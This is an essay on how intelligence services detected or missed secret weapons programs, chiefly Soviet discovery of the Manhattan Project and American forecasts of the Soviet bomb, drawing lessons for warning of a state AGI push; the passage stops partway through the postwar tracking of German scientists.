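# How well intelligence services detected secret crash weapons programs, and what that says about warning of a state push for AGI

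## What it means to warn of a secret crash program

Intelligence services have long tried to find out whether foreign governments are secretly building new kinds of weapons, and to do so in time for their own leaders to act. Their record is mixed. During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence discovered the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. American analysts later knew that Stalin wanted a bomb too, but misjudged when he would get it. India's nuclear tests of 1998 surprised Washington, and the Soviet Union kept most of a vast germ weapons program hidden from the West until 1989. Governments have also been alarmed by programs that turned out to be small or nonexistent. The same problem now arises with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some official bodies have proposed national programs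 to build it, and a state that began one might well want to keep it secret.

A government hears that a rival's physicists have stopped publishing, and that a factory is producing a rare metal in quantities no ordinary industry could use. Each report has a possible innocent explanation, and either source may be mistaken or lying. The government must decide whether to believe that a secret, urgent program has begun. Alex Bollfrass, a scholar of nuclear security, writes in Good Authority that overestimates can lead to needless confrontation, as with Iraq in 2003, while underestimates end in the sudden discovery that the other side already has the weapon.

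### Signatures, indicators and estimates

A *crash program* is a heavily funded effort, usually secret, to reach one technical goal as fast as possible. An *AGI push* is a concentrated, state-directed effort to build AGI before rivals do. How closely an AGI push would resemble the weapons programs of the last century is an important open question.

Outsiders rarely see a whole program, only its *signatures*, the observable traces that an activity leaves, such as a purchase, a building, a missing publication or radioactive dust. An *indicator* is a signature that analysts have chosen in advance to watch for. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002), a textbook first written in the early 1970s for American intelligence analysts, distinguishes an indicator, which is a step that analysts expect an adversary to take, from an *indication*, which is information that the adversary is actually taking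 it.

A case from the early Cold War shows the difference. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that a plant there had started making very pure metallic calcium, which was shipped through Berlin to the Soviet Union. Calcium that pure can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, argues that only nuclear work could explain the amount. The shipments were a signature, and the engineer's report was an indication. Calcium probably would not have appeared on a list of indicators that Americans drew up from their own experience, because the United States made its uranium metal with magnesium.

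Analysts use such fragments to write an *estimate*, a formal judgment about something they cannot observe directly. In 1946 the CIA told its readers that any attempt to project Soviet weapons production ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork".

*Strategic warning* is notice that a rival has begun or decided on something dangerous, given early enough for leaders to act. Grabo admits that the term has no single accepted definition, and she wrote mainly about armies preparing to attack, not about laboratories, but two of her points still apply. A warning is an inference that nobody can confirm until it is too late to be useful, and it achieves nothing unless the people in charge receive it and act on it. In mid-November 1950, an American interagency committee gave substantial though not very forceful warning that China was likely to intervene in Korea on a large scale, but nobody halted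 the Allied advance. The Chinese offensive came about ten days later, and people have called the episode an intelligence failure ever since.

Something similar can happen when the evidence is public. According to *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, shocked policymakers in Washington but few AI researchers, who had been able to follow Chinese progress through papers and patents. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the difference to the two groups not talking to each other often enough.

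### Four things to warn of

Warning of a secret weapons program can mean knowing any of at least four things: that the program exists, how far along it is, that leaders have decided to take the last step, and that they have taken it. An intelligence service may judge one of these well and another badly.

In the early 1940s, Soviet intelligence had to establish whether the Western allies were building an atomic bomb at all. Western services later faced the same question about Soviet germ weapons. When the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, it was embarking on a massive expansion of its own program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Officials and analysts have also wrongly concluded that secret programs existed. Soviet officials came to believe in a secret American germ program that did not exist,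 and in 2002 American analysts judged that Iraq had kept up its banned weapons programs, but the invading forces found no evidence of them.

Between 1945 and 1949, the Americans took it for granted that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb and argued over when it would have one, but they misjudged its progress. The wartime fear of a German bomb was also mostly a mistake about progress, since German physicists really were working on uranium. Bollfrass compared how American, British and German services tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War and found that the larger and more complex the program, the less accurate the assessments. A big program's size may make it both easy to notice and hard to measure.

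India is a test case for the third kind of warning, which is warning of a decision. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998) recounts that specialists had known since India's first nuclear explosion in 1974 that it could set off another at any time. They did not know whether a government in Delhi would order one. American agencies saw preparations for a test in 1995 but missed the tests of 1998. A decision leaves far fewer detectable signs than a factory does, and in 1998 apparently only a small circle of senior officials and ministers knew of the plan. Sometimes there is no decision to detect yet, and Bollfrass remarks that even a country's leaders may not know whether it wants the weapon.

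An intelligence service can also detect the last step itself. In September 1949 the United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test from radioactive dust that its aircraft had collected. This was too late to warn of the bomb, but it was still useful because the Soviet Union did not yet have a stockpile. In 1946 the CIA had estimated that a stockpile would take at least three years after the first bomb. The last step of an AGI push is less clear. It might be the completion of a training run or a government's first use of the system.

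### Four obstacles

Warning involves judging both a rival's *capability*, what it can do, and its *intention*, what it means to do. Under an old military maxim, intelligence officers should judge only capabilities. Grabo thinks the maxim is sound for a commander in the field but inadequate for a government, which will always want to know what is going to happen. She also doubts that intentions are always harder to judge than capabilities. In the spring of 1944, German generals could be quite sure that the Allies meant to use the forces they had gathered in England. She concedes that this is an extreme example, and weapons programs seldom offer one so clear. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, says that many legitimate plants could make chemical weapons, so the ability to make them proves nothing about intent.

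*Mirror-imaging* means assuming that a foreign government will reason and act as one's own would. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, discusses it in an essay on analysts' errors, reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce 2016). His example is the Americans who tried to judge the intentions of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The nuclear missiles Khrushchev sent to Cuba took Washington by surprise. Davis acknowledges that many of the analysts had studied Khrushchev and other Soviet leaders for years, and that such experts resent being accused of mirror-imaging. But he argues that when they don't know enough to predict what a foreign leader will do, they assume he will do what would make sense to them.

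A rival may also practice *denial and deception*. Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, define denial as blocking information from which an opponent could learn the truth, and deception as leading the opponent to believe something false. India practiced denial in 1998 when it avoided test preparations that satellites would readily pick up. Egypt practiced deception before the October 1973 war. CIA analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilizing, but they reasoned that Egypt would need years to rebuild its air force before it could fight Israel. Egypt's leaders reinforced the belief that they could do nothing without new aircraft, while planning all along to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles. It must have helped them that the analysts already believed this. The analysts' assessment that war was unlikely reached the Secretary of State hours after he had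 heard from others that it had begun. Davis uses the story to illustrate confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes.

A government can also use *civilian cover*, hiding weapons work inside institutions that do, or appear to do, ordinary civilian work. The standard example is Biopreparat, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet germ weapons program, describe as an ostensibly civilian organization set up to manage a top secret project in genetic engineering. Biological weapons work is well suited to civilian cover. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million, and the equipment is sold for commercial use. Nuclear work is harder to disguise, but Bollfrass found that intelligence services were more likely to misread nuclear programs that also produced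 energy.

### What a bomb requires

Most of the cases concern nuclear weapons. A bomb needs a material that can sustain a chain reaction, in which atoms split when they absorb a neutron and release more neutrons that split other atoms. Uranium-235 can do this, but it makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993) describes two main ways to get material for a bomb. A state can enrich uranium, separating out the uranium-235 until it is highly concentrated. Or it can put uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically.

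A bomb needs only a small amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but producing it takes a large industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a significant amount. To make plutonium, as both the Americans and the Soviets did in the 1940s, a state must find and mine ore, refine it into uranium metal with very pure chemicals, feed the metal to a large reactor, and build a second plant to process the intensely radioactive product. Producing the material is the most difficult and expensive part of making a bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the cheapest open program, able to make one bomb a year, would cost about $200 million, and that a larger secret one would cost 10 to 50 times as much, with no assurance that it would work or stay hidden. Outsiders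 have their best chance of noticing a program while it is producing this material, yet Western agencies failed to detect the electromagnetic equipment Iraq was using to enrich uranium before the Gulf War of 1991.

Once they have the material, the builders still need explosives to force it together fast enough and electronics to set them off. They usually then test the bomb, though a test is not strictly necessary. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a competent designer could trust a simple bomb without one, but states that want light warheads for missiles, or thermonuclear weapons, have much more reason to test. Because a nuclear explosion of any size is hard to conceal, historians and intelligence services find it convenient to treat a test as the last step.

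### The cases and the record

A historical case is useful here if a state ran an urgent weapons program in secret, or a rival thought it did, and if enough records have since emerged to show what the rival knew at the time. The cases have to include false alarms, because if we looked only at programs that turned out to be real, every suspicious purchase would seem to have been a reliable sign. The cases that meet these conditions are not a random sample, since most are famous and most are American, Soviet or British.

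The documentary record is also incomplete, because governments choose what to declassify. Steury's account of the German scientists and the Bitterfeld calcium relies on two articles by Henry Lowenhaupt, who had worked on the problem at the CIA, and the documents behind those articles are not available. When Best wrote about India in August 1998, the official review of the failure was still secret, so he had to rely on what its chairman, Admiral David Jeremiah, had said at a press conference. For the Soviet germ program, Leitenberg and Zilinskas had to work from interviews with former scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and whatever the British and American governments had released.

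Failures also attract more attention than successes. Legislators and journalists investigate when something has gone wrong, so the public sees the errors and not what Bollfrass calls "the baseline of competence". By his count, American and British estimates of nuclear programs were right well over 90 percent of the time, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. By contrast, Koch's *Weapons grade* reports research by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo, who sees a decades-old American habit of exaggerating nuclear threats. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, since an analyst could easily understate the progress of existing programs while overstating how many countries will start one.

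It is also hard to judge how accurate warnings have been. Abbot Smith, a CIA officer, admitted in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that whenever he gave a talk, someone asked how accurate the estimates had been, and that his answer was usually vague and unconvincing. One difficulty is that a warning may help prevent the event it predicts. In 1995, American agencies saw an Indian nuclear test coming, American diplomats protested, and no test took place. Judged only by what happened, a prediction of that test would count as wrong, although many observers credit the protest with stopping it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) objects more generally to sorting warnings into successes and failures.

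Hindsight also distorts the record. Davis observes that critics who know how the story ended tend to overrate how well they would have done. Later accounts can also exaggerate the original errors. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the Soviet bomb came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated. But the estimates Steury quotes gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one, so the error was about four years measured against the first date and less than one against the second. There may also have been secret programs that no foreign service found and no defector described, and we can't learn about those from the archives.

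## How the Soviet Union detected the Manhattan Project, 1941–1945

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, with British help, and built the bombs dropped on Japan in August 1945. The project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet intelligence learned of the work that led to the project. Britain had only just decided to try for a bomb, and the United States had not yet committed to building one. But the Soviet Union did not begin its own crash program until August 1945, almost four years later.

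### What Soviet physicists already knew

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and physicists in several countries soon saw that the process might lead to a bomb. Whether anyone could build one during the coming war depended on how much uranium-235 it needed. If it needed tons, no country could separate enough in time. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that kilograms would be enough. The historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton started from the same earlier paper by Peierls that he and Frisch had used, and arrived at about 10 kilograms. The German invasion of June 1941 kept them from publishing the result.

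Most senior Soviet scientists thought a bomb was far off. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, bypassed them and appealed to the defense commissar. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, wrote that uranium would very likely serve as an explosive of unheard-of power, and asked for a special laboratory. Leading scientists in Moscow had already criticized the idea, and he did not get his laboratory. So the Soviet government had scientists who could understand a stolen report on the bomb, but they had not agreed that anyone could build a bomb soon.

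### The MAUD report reaches Moscow

The Birmingham calculation led the British government to set up a committee of six physicists, code-named MAUD. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, and that Britain might have one in two or three years. Churchill approved the work. In October Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, briefed President Roosevelt on the findings. That same month the findings also reached the NKVD, the Soviet security police, which ran its own foreign spies. An agent in London had given them to Anatoly Gorsky, the NKVD's chief officer at the Soviet embassy.

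*Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), an article in the Russian physics journal *Uspekhi*, cites archival documents that date the NKVD's response to the British report. NKVD officers in Moscow summarized the report sometime between 3 and 10 October 1941. On 10 October the head of the NKVD's Fourth Special Department sent a memorandum to Lavrentii Beria, who ran the NKVD, about foreign work on atomic weapons and the need to organize such work in the Soviet Union. At least one official had therefore drawn the right conclusion within about a week, but Beria did not act on it.

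The Soviets could hardly have had better strategic warning than this. It arrived before the Americans had an organized project, and the Soviets learned from it how much uranium a bomb would take, how the British planned to enrich it, and roughly how long the British would need.

Historians have argued over whether John Cairncross or Donald Maclean gave Gorsky the report. Both belonged to the Cambridge Five, a group of well-placed British officials who spied for Moscow. Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister who, as the historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum, sat on the committee supervising the British atomic work, so its papers came through his office. Holloway's book names Cairncross as "almost certainly" the source, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books. But documents that the KGB prepared for a Russian journal identified the source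 as Maclean, under the code name Leaf, and a letter to The New York Review of Books reported that Cairncross denied passing the atomic papers. In a KGB memorandum that came to light in 1998, Pavel Fitin, the wartime head of foreign intelligence, credited Cairncross with providing the first atomic material. Burrell (1998), in *Did the fifth man hand the A-bomb secret to Russia?*, gives Cairncross's code name as Liszt, which is spelled the same in Russian as the word for leaf. Both sets of documents may therefore refer to the same agent, and whoever added Maclean's name in a footnote may have guessed wrong.

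The historian Donald Cameron Watt warned at the time that such releases show what the KGB wants people to believe. He had reason to be wary, because in the early 1990s KGB veterans described in their memoirs a Los Alamos spy called Perseus, whom Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, call an invention meant to protect a real agent who was still alive. But the memorandum fits what other evidence makes clear about Cairncross's access, and the case that he was the source looks strong.

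Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and joined Peierls's group in Birmingham, began passing what he knew to Moscow at about the same time. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Soviet files that date his recruitment to August 1941 and his first delivery to September, which would be earlier than the MAUD report. Fitin may still have been right to put Cairncross first, because Fuchs initially worked for the GRU, the rival military intelligence service.

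### Why the journals fell silent

American physicists began withholding their results before any government told them to. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who feared a German bomb, asked colleagues in several countries not to publish work on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed. In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee to which journal editors could send papers they were unsure about publishing. Breit handled those on uranium, and authors generally agreed to wait. One important exception was the discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium. The *Physical Review* printed it in June 1940, and British physicists protested. After that, American journals published almost nothing important on fission. The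 scientists who identified plutonium in early 1941 submitted their papers to the *Physical Review*, which held them until 1946.

Georgy Flerov was one of the people who noticed the lack of American publications on nuclear physics. He was a former student of Igor Kurchatov, the nuclear physicist who would later lead the Soviet project. In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. They published a note in the *Physical Review*, and the Americans did not respond. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, believes that they ignored it on purpose to hide their own interest. That is possible, though one unanswered paper would prove little. By early 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Soviet air force. He looked through American journals for new work on nuclear physics, found none, and concluded that the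 United States had a secret project.

A halt in publication can reveal a secret program only to readers who know what would normally be published. Physicists had published around a hundred papers on fission in 1939, in open competition with one another, and anyone in the field could name a dozen who were unlikely to have lost interest. When they all stopped publishing at once, it was probably for the same reason. Withholding the papers kept their contents secret, but it also showed specialists like Flerov that there was something to withhold.

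Flerov was right, but his inference was not safe. Kurchatov had also stopped publishing on fission, but he was not building a bomb. He had spent the late summer and autumn of 1941 with the Black Sea Fleet, where his team demagnetized more than 50 ships to protect them from German mines. A foreigner who read Soviet journals in 1942 and reasoned as Flerov did would have raised a false alarm. Many American physicists had likewise left to work on radar. To rule out ordinary war work, Flerov would have needed to check whether fission papers had declined faster than papers in other branches of physics. Even then, he could not have learned from the journals how large the American effort was, which methods it used or when it might succeed. The MAUD report covered much of that for the British work.

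### How much Flerov's letter mattered

Flerov is the main figure in the popular story. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says that, as a young officer, he noticed the missing articles and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb, and that the army released him from the front once intelligence had confirmed he was right.

Flerov got leave to argue his case before scientists in Kazan. He wrote to Kurchatov with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and when Kurchatov did not reply, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942. If another country built the weapon first, he warned, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of having dropped the work. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

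The dates count against the popular version, in which Flerov's letter prompted Stalin to act. When Flerov wrote in April 1942, the NKVD had already held the MAUD report for six months. Stalin signed the order to resume uranium research five months later, on 28 September. In his account to the Nuclear Museum, Holloway attributes the order to reports of German atomic work that had reached Stalin by another route, and to the physicist Abram Ioffe, who drafted it. He doesn't mention Flerov's letter. Neither do Kovalchuk and colleagues, although they work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory and name Flerov several times as one of its founding scientists. They write only that the leadership listened to a number of scientists whose views the intelligence supported. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made any difference.

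Another of Flerov's letters more plausibly influenced the decision. He sent it to Sergei Kaftanov, the State Defense Committee's official for science, who confirmed receiving it, and some Russian writers treat it as the decisive letter. Kaftanov had direct access to the people who made the decision, and in February 1943 he became one of the two officials overseeing the uranium work day to day. So Flerov may well have helped persuade an influential official.

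The documents do not show that espionage alone prompted Stalin's order either. Beria's memorandum to Stalin, which reviewed the foreign work and recommended a Soviet effort, is dated 6 October 1942, eight days after Stalin signed the order. The memorandum therefore cannot have prompted it, though Stalin may have heard the substance earlier. The order most probably had several causes, including fear of a German bomb, Ioffe's advice and what Stalin had learned from the spies' reports. Flerov probably played a small part. If he had never written, Moscow would still have known of the British project, and in far more detail than he could supply.

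### What Kurchatov learned from the stolen papers

Stalin's order required the Academy of Sciences to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The NKVD did not show the MAUD report to a nuclear physicist who could judge it until October or November 1942, a full year after it had reached Moscow. That physicist was Kurchatov, who was about to take charge of the research. On 27 November he sent his assessment to Vyacheslav Molotov, the senior minister then responsible for the project. According to Holloway's summary, Kurchatov found that the bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought and that very good physicists had clearly written the report. Kurchatov also concluded that Soviet research had fallen behind.

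Kurchatov wrote a series of such reviews during 1943. In early March he told his superiors that the British material was of enormous value because it would let Soviet scientists skip many laborious stages of research. Two weeks later he picked out scattered remarks suggesting that plutonium would also work in a bomb, which would avoid the need to separate uranium-235. He asked the intelligence service to find out what American laboratories had done on plutonium, so his reviews now helped direct the spying abroad. In another survey, sent to Molotov on 30 July 1943, he asked for 100 tons of uranium by the end of 1945.

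The reviews also gave some protection against deception. It is easy to invent a secret project, but much harder to invent pages of consistent nuclear measurements that also match experiments the victim can repeat. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at a physics institute, write that the intelligence would have been useless if Soviet physicists had not checked it with their own calculations. Their affiliation may bias them toward this view, but Soviet designers did keep checking stolen data to the end.

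In the autumn of 1944, after working through 3,000 new pages of intelligence, Kurchatov wrote to Beria that foreign governments had concentrated scientific and engineering power on the uranium problem on a scale unprecedented in the history of science (Kurchatov, 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, to Lavrenti Beria*). He called the Soviet position "completely unsatisfactory".

### What Soviet intelligence knew in October 1944

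Kurchatov's letter is dated 29 September 1944. That day Beria ordered the state security commissariat, which had split from the NKVD and now ran foreign intelligence, to report on how it was getting more detailed information about uranium work abroad. The commissar, Merkulov, replied on 2 October.

Merkulov wrote in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944) that two Soviet officers in the United States, Zarubin and Kheifets, had obtained important data on the start of the American work in 1942 and 1943 through contacts in the American Communist Party. He claimed that one of these contacts was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had supposedly told the Soviets in 1942 that work had begun, and had helped several of their trusted sources get access to it. Merkulov then asked permission to cut all contact between American Communists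 and scientists working on uranium. An officer, Mironov, had denounced Zarubin and Kheifets, and Stalin had dissolved the international Communist organization through which they worked. Merkulov also mentioned other, unspecified complications in America.

Historians have treated the letter with caution because it is available only through a book by Jerrold and Leona Schecter, and some specialists doubt that it is authentic. In *Was Oppenheimer a Soviet Spy?* (Schecter, Schecter and colleagues), the Schecters argue that Oppenheimer helped Soviet intelligence without formally becoming an agent. The historian Gregg Herken replies that Kheifets had good reason to boast of a famous recruit, since his superiors had already dismissed him once, and that a spy in Oppenheimer's position could have given Moscow every secret of the bomb much sooner than it got them. His verdict is "not proven". Herken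 (2023), in *Was Robert Oppenheimer a spy?*, adds a document from February 1944 in which an officer told Merkulov that he did not know whether anyone had recruited Oppenheimer, which is difficult to reconcile with what Merkulov wrote eight months later. Haynes and Klehr, in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, conclude that Oppenheimer had once been a Communist but was never a spy.

If the letter is genuine, it is more useful as evidence about the spying operation. Three years after the MAUD report, Soviet intelligence knew that the American project existed, roughly when it had started and which scientists mattered. Kurchatov's letter shows that it also had thousands of pages of research papers. It lacked a safe way of reaching the scientists, since the Communist contacts that had served it so well at first now looked dangerous. It also had nobody reporting from inside Los Alamos. Fuchs had moved there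 in August 1944, but his courier lost touch with him until early 1945.

### The sources at Los Alamos

But within a few months, Fuchs resumed contact, and three other people at the laboratory also supplied information. Theodore Hall, a very young physicist working on the plutonium bomb, offered his services to the Soviets in New York in the autumn of 1944. David Greenglass was an army machinist whose brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a group of spies. Oscar Seborer was an army technician trained in electrical engineering.

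The spies' most important information concerned plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor gives off stray neutrons because some of its atoms split spontaneously, as Flerov's uranium did but far more often. If the designers fired one piece of plutonium into another, as they could with uranium-235, these neutrons would start the chain reaction too early and the bomb would fizzle. The Americans discovered this in 1944 and turned to implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the plutonium from all sides. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure and learned of the problem only from the spies. In June 1945 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed its design. Kovalchuk and colleagues think espionage saved the Soviet project about a year, while Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, say it saved several.

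How much each man contributed is harder to say. The Los Alamos National Laboratory regards Fuchs as by far the most damaging. Hall's material also covered the plutonium bomb, and because he and Fuchs worked independently, Moscow could compare what they sent, which must have helped. Greenglass supplied rough sketches of parts of the explosive system. Historians did not identify Seborer until 2019, when Klehr and Haynes found him in FBI files. Their main evidence is a series of conversations in 1954 and 1955 between an FBI informant and Isidore Needleman, a Communist lawyer. Needleman wrote on a piece of paper that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper. Needleman was not a physicist, and it remains unclear what Seborer gave the Soviets.

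Holloway judges in *Stalin and the Bomb* that spies had given Moscow a good overall understanding of the American effort by early 1945. By the summer Moscow also knew many of the details. Shortly before the first American test, agents reported that it would take place on 10 July and use a plutonium device with an expected yield of 5 kilotons. This was a very good forecast of a secret event, although the test took place on 16 July and was about four times as powerful as predicted.

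Soviet intelligence detected the program and followed its progress but missed the American decision to use the bomb. Holloway has seen no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to use it against Japan. When President Truman told him at the Potsdam conference that the United States had a weapon of unusual force, Stalin already knew about the project and showed little reaction, but Hiroshima still came as a shock. He had planned to attack Japan on 10 August and moved the attack forward by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before the Soviet Union entered it.

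### Why good warning produced a slow response

The Cambridge agents sent so much excellent material that Beria suspected a British trap. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, he thought the atomic reports were probably a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. Kovalchuk and colleagues write, more kindly, that he treated the information with the utmost care. His suspicion was reasonable, because a false atomic project would have been an attractive way to waste an enemy's resources, and British intelligence was feeding false reports to Germany through double agents. But Beria could have tested the material by showing it to a good nuclear physicist, and he waited a year to do that. When officials asked scientists in 1942 whether to resume the research, they did not tell them about the intelligence, which was the best evidence that a bomb was practical.

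The war also limited the Soviet response. In October 1941 the German army was advancing on Moscow, and the British expected to need two or three years to build a bomb. Stalin's order of September 1942 coincided with the battle of Stalingrad. Kurchatov began work with 20 kilograms of uranium, a gram of radium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments. Early in 1944 his laboratory had 100 people, including support staff. He could not easily recruit more because everyone he wanted was already doing war work.

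Even the physicists asked to lead the work doubted that a bomb would be ready in time for the war. Molotov later recalled that when he asked Pyotr Kapitsa to build one, Kapitsa said it was a matter for the future and not a weapon of this war. According to Holloway, Kurchatov hesitated to take the post because he doubted that the project could help defeat Germany and wasn't sure it was the right use of his time. The lack of uranium added to the doubts. Nobody had seriously prospected for it, and as late as August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough.

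For 1941 and 1942 these reasons seem sufficient. A country fighting for its survival had little to gain from a weapon it could not finish before the war ended. The reasons are much weaker for late 1944, when Germany was losing and Kurchatov was pleading for support. Beria took over the project that December and it began to move faster, but Holloway estimates that in the first months of 1945 it still employed about 1,000 people or fewer. By May, Beria and Kurchatov had better information about the American program than almost anyone in Washington had about the Soviet one, yet they asked for only another 400 people at the laboratory.

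The Soviet project became a crash program only after Hiroshima. Spies' reports had already shown Stalin that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and probably that they would succeed, but only the bombing, which needed no interpretation, convinced him that he could not wait for a bomb of his own. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack, he set up a special committee under Beria with authority over the whole effort. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, a large share of whom were mining or looking for uranium.

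### Why Germany did not find out

Germany had capable nuclear physicists and strong reasons to watch its enemies, but it did not detect the Manhattan Project. It had no source comparable to Fuchs or Cairncross. British counterintelligence controlled the German agents in Britain, and the FBI had arrested a large German spy ring in the United States in 1941. Soviet intelligence could draw on sympathizers who saw themselves as helping an ally, including scientists who had fled Hitler and were unlikely to help Germany.

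The German physicists also gave their intelligence services little reason to look. They had not worked out clearly how little uranium-235 a bomb needed. In 1942, when the armaments minister Albert Speer asked Werner Heisenberg what his research would cost, Heisenberg asked for so little money that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that historians still dispute whether Heisenberg made an error, never really tried, or held back deliberately. Heisenberg seems to have assumed that the Americans could not do in wartime what Germany could not. He was in British custody at Farm Hall, a country house where hidden microphones recorded the prisoners, when the BBC announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. His first explanation was that some dilettante had talked the Americans into believing they had an atomic bomb.

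## Why American estimates missed the Soviet bomb, 1945–1949

On 24 August 1949 American intelligence analysts repeated their forecast that the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The first Soviet test took place five days later. The analysts did have evidence about the program. Western intelligence had sources inside a German factory that supplied it, and by 1948 knew the factory's shipments box by box.

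### How the forecasts changed

The first forecast was one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons that the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) finished on 31 October 1946. ORE wrote national estimates for the CIA and, until 1947, for its small predecessor. Its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and a stockpile by 1956. American analysts revisited the question regularly after that.

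| Date of forecast | Earliest possible bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

In July 1948, the British Joint Intelligence Committee forecast that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951, reasoning mainly from the shortage of suitable uranium.

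Steury remarks that further analysis made the American projections more precise but less accurate. In 1946 the analysts had allowed for a bomb at the start of 1950, but by July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953, nearly four years too late. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible". The closest estimate was January 1950, a worst case that analysts worked out in June 1947 and dropped within six months.

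### Following the German scientists

The people who tracked the Soviet program were nuclear physicists and engineers, many from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. At first they expected to follow Soviet research through published papers. But Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic work openly when the war began, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union.

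German scientists were easier to follow. In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl, whose team at the Auer company had made uranium metal for Germany's wartime research, had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Max Vollmer, a physical chemist, went too. By the end of the year, according to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, it was clear that the Soviets were gathering well over a hundred technicians around a few good scientists. Nobody in the West knew what each group would work on, or where.

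Riehl usually wrote home from a Moscow post box, but in October 1946 he sent his former secretary a letter postmarked Elektrostal, a steel town about 40 miles east of Moscow, and she mentioned it to an agent. A German scientist named Adolf Krebs had also seen Riehl at Elektrostal, after Soviet officers flew Krebs to Moscow without his consent for a job interview. Krebs turned the job down, the Soviets let him go home to East Germany, and he fled to the West. He reported that Riehl was making uranium metal on a production scale in electric furnaces, that Hertz's group was working on isotope separation, and that Vollmer's was working on heavy water, which some types of reactor need. British intelligence had meanwhile found out that a ten-ton freight car of uranium ore was leaving the Jachymov mines in Czechoslovakia for Elektrostal every ten days.

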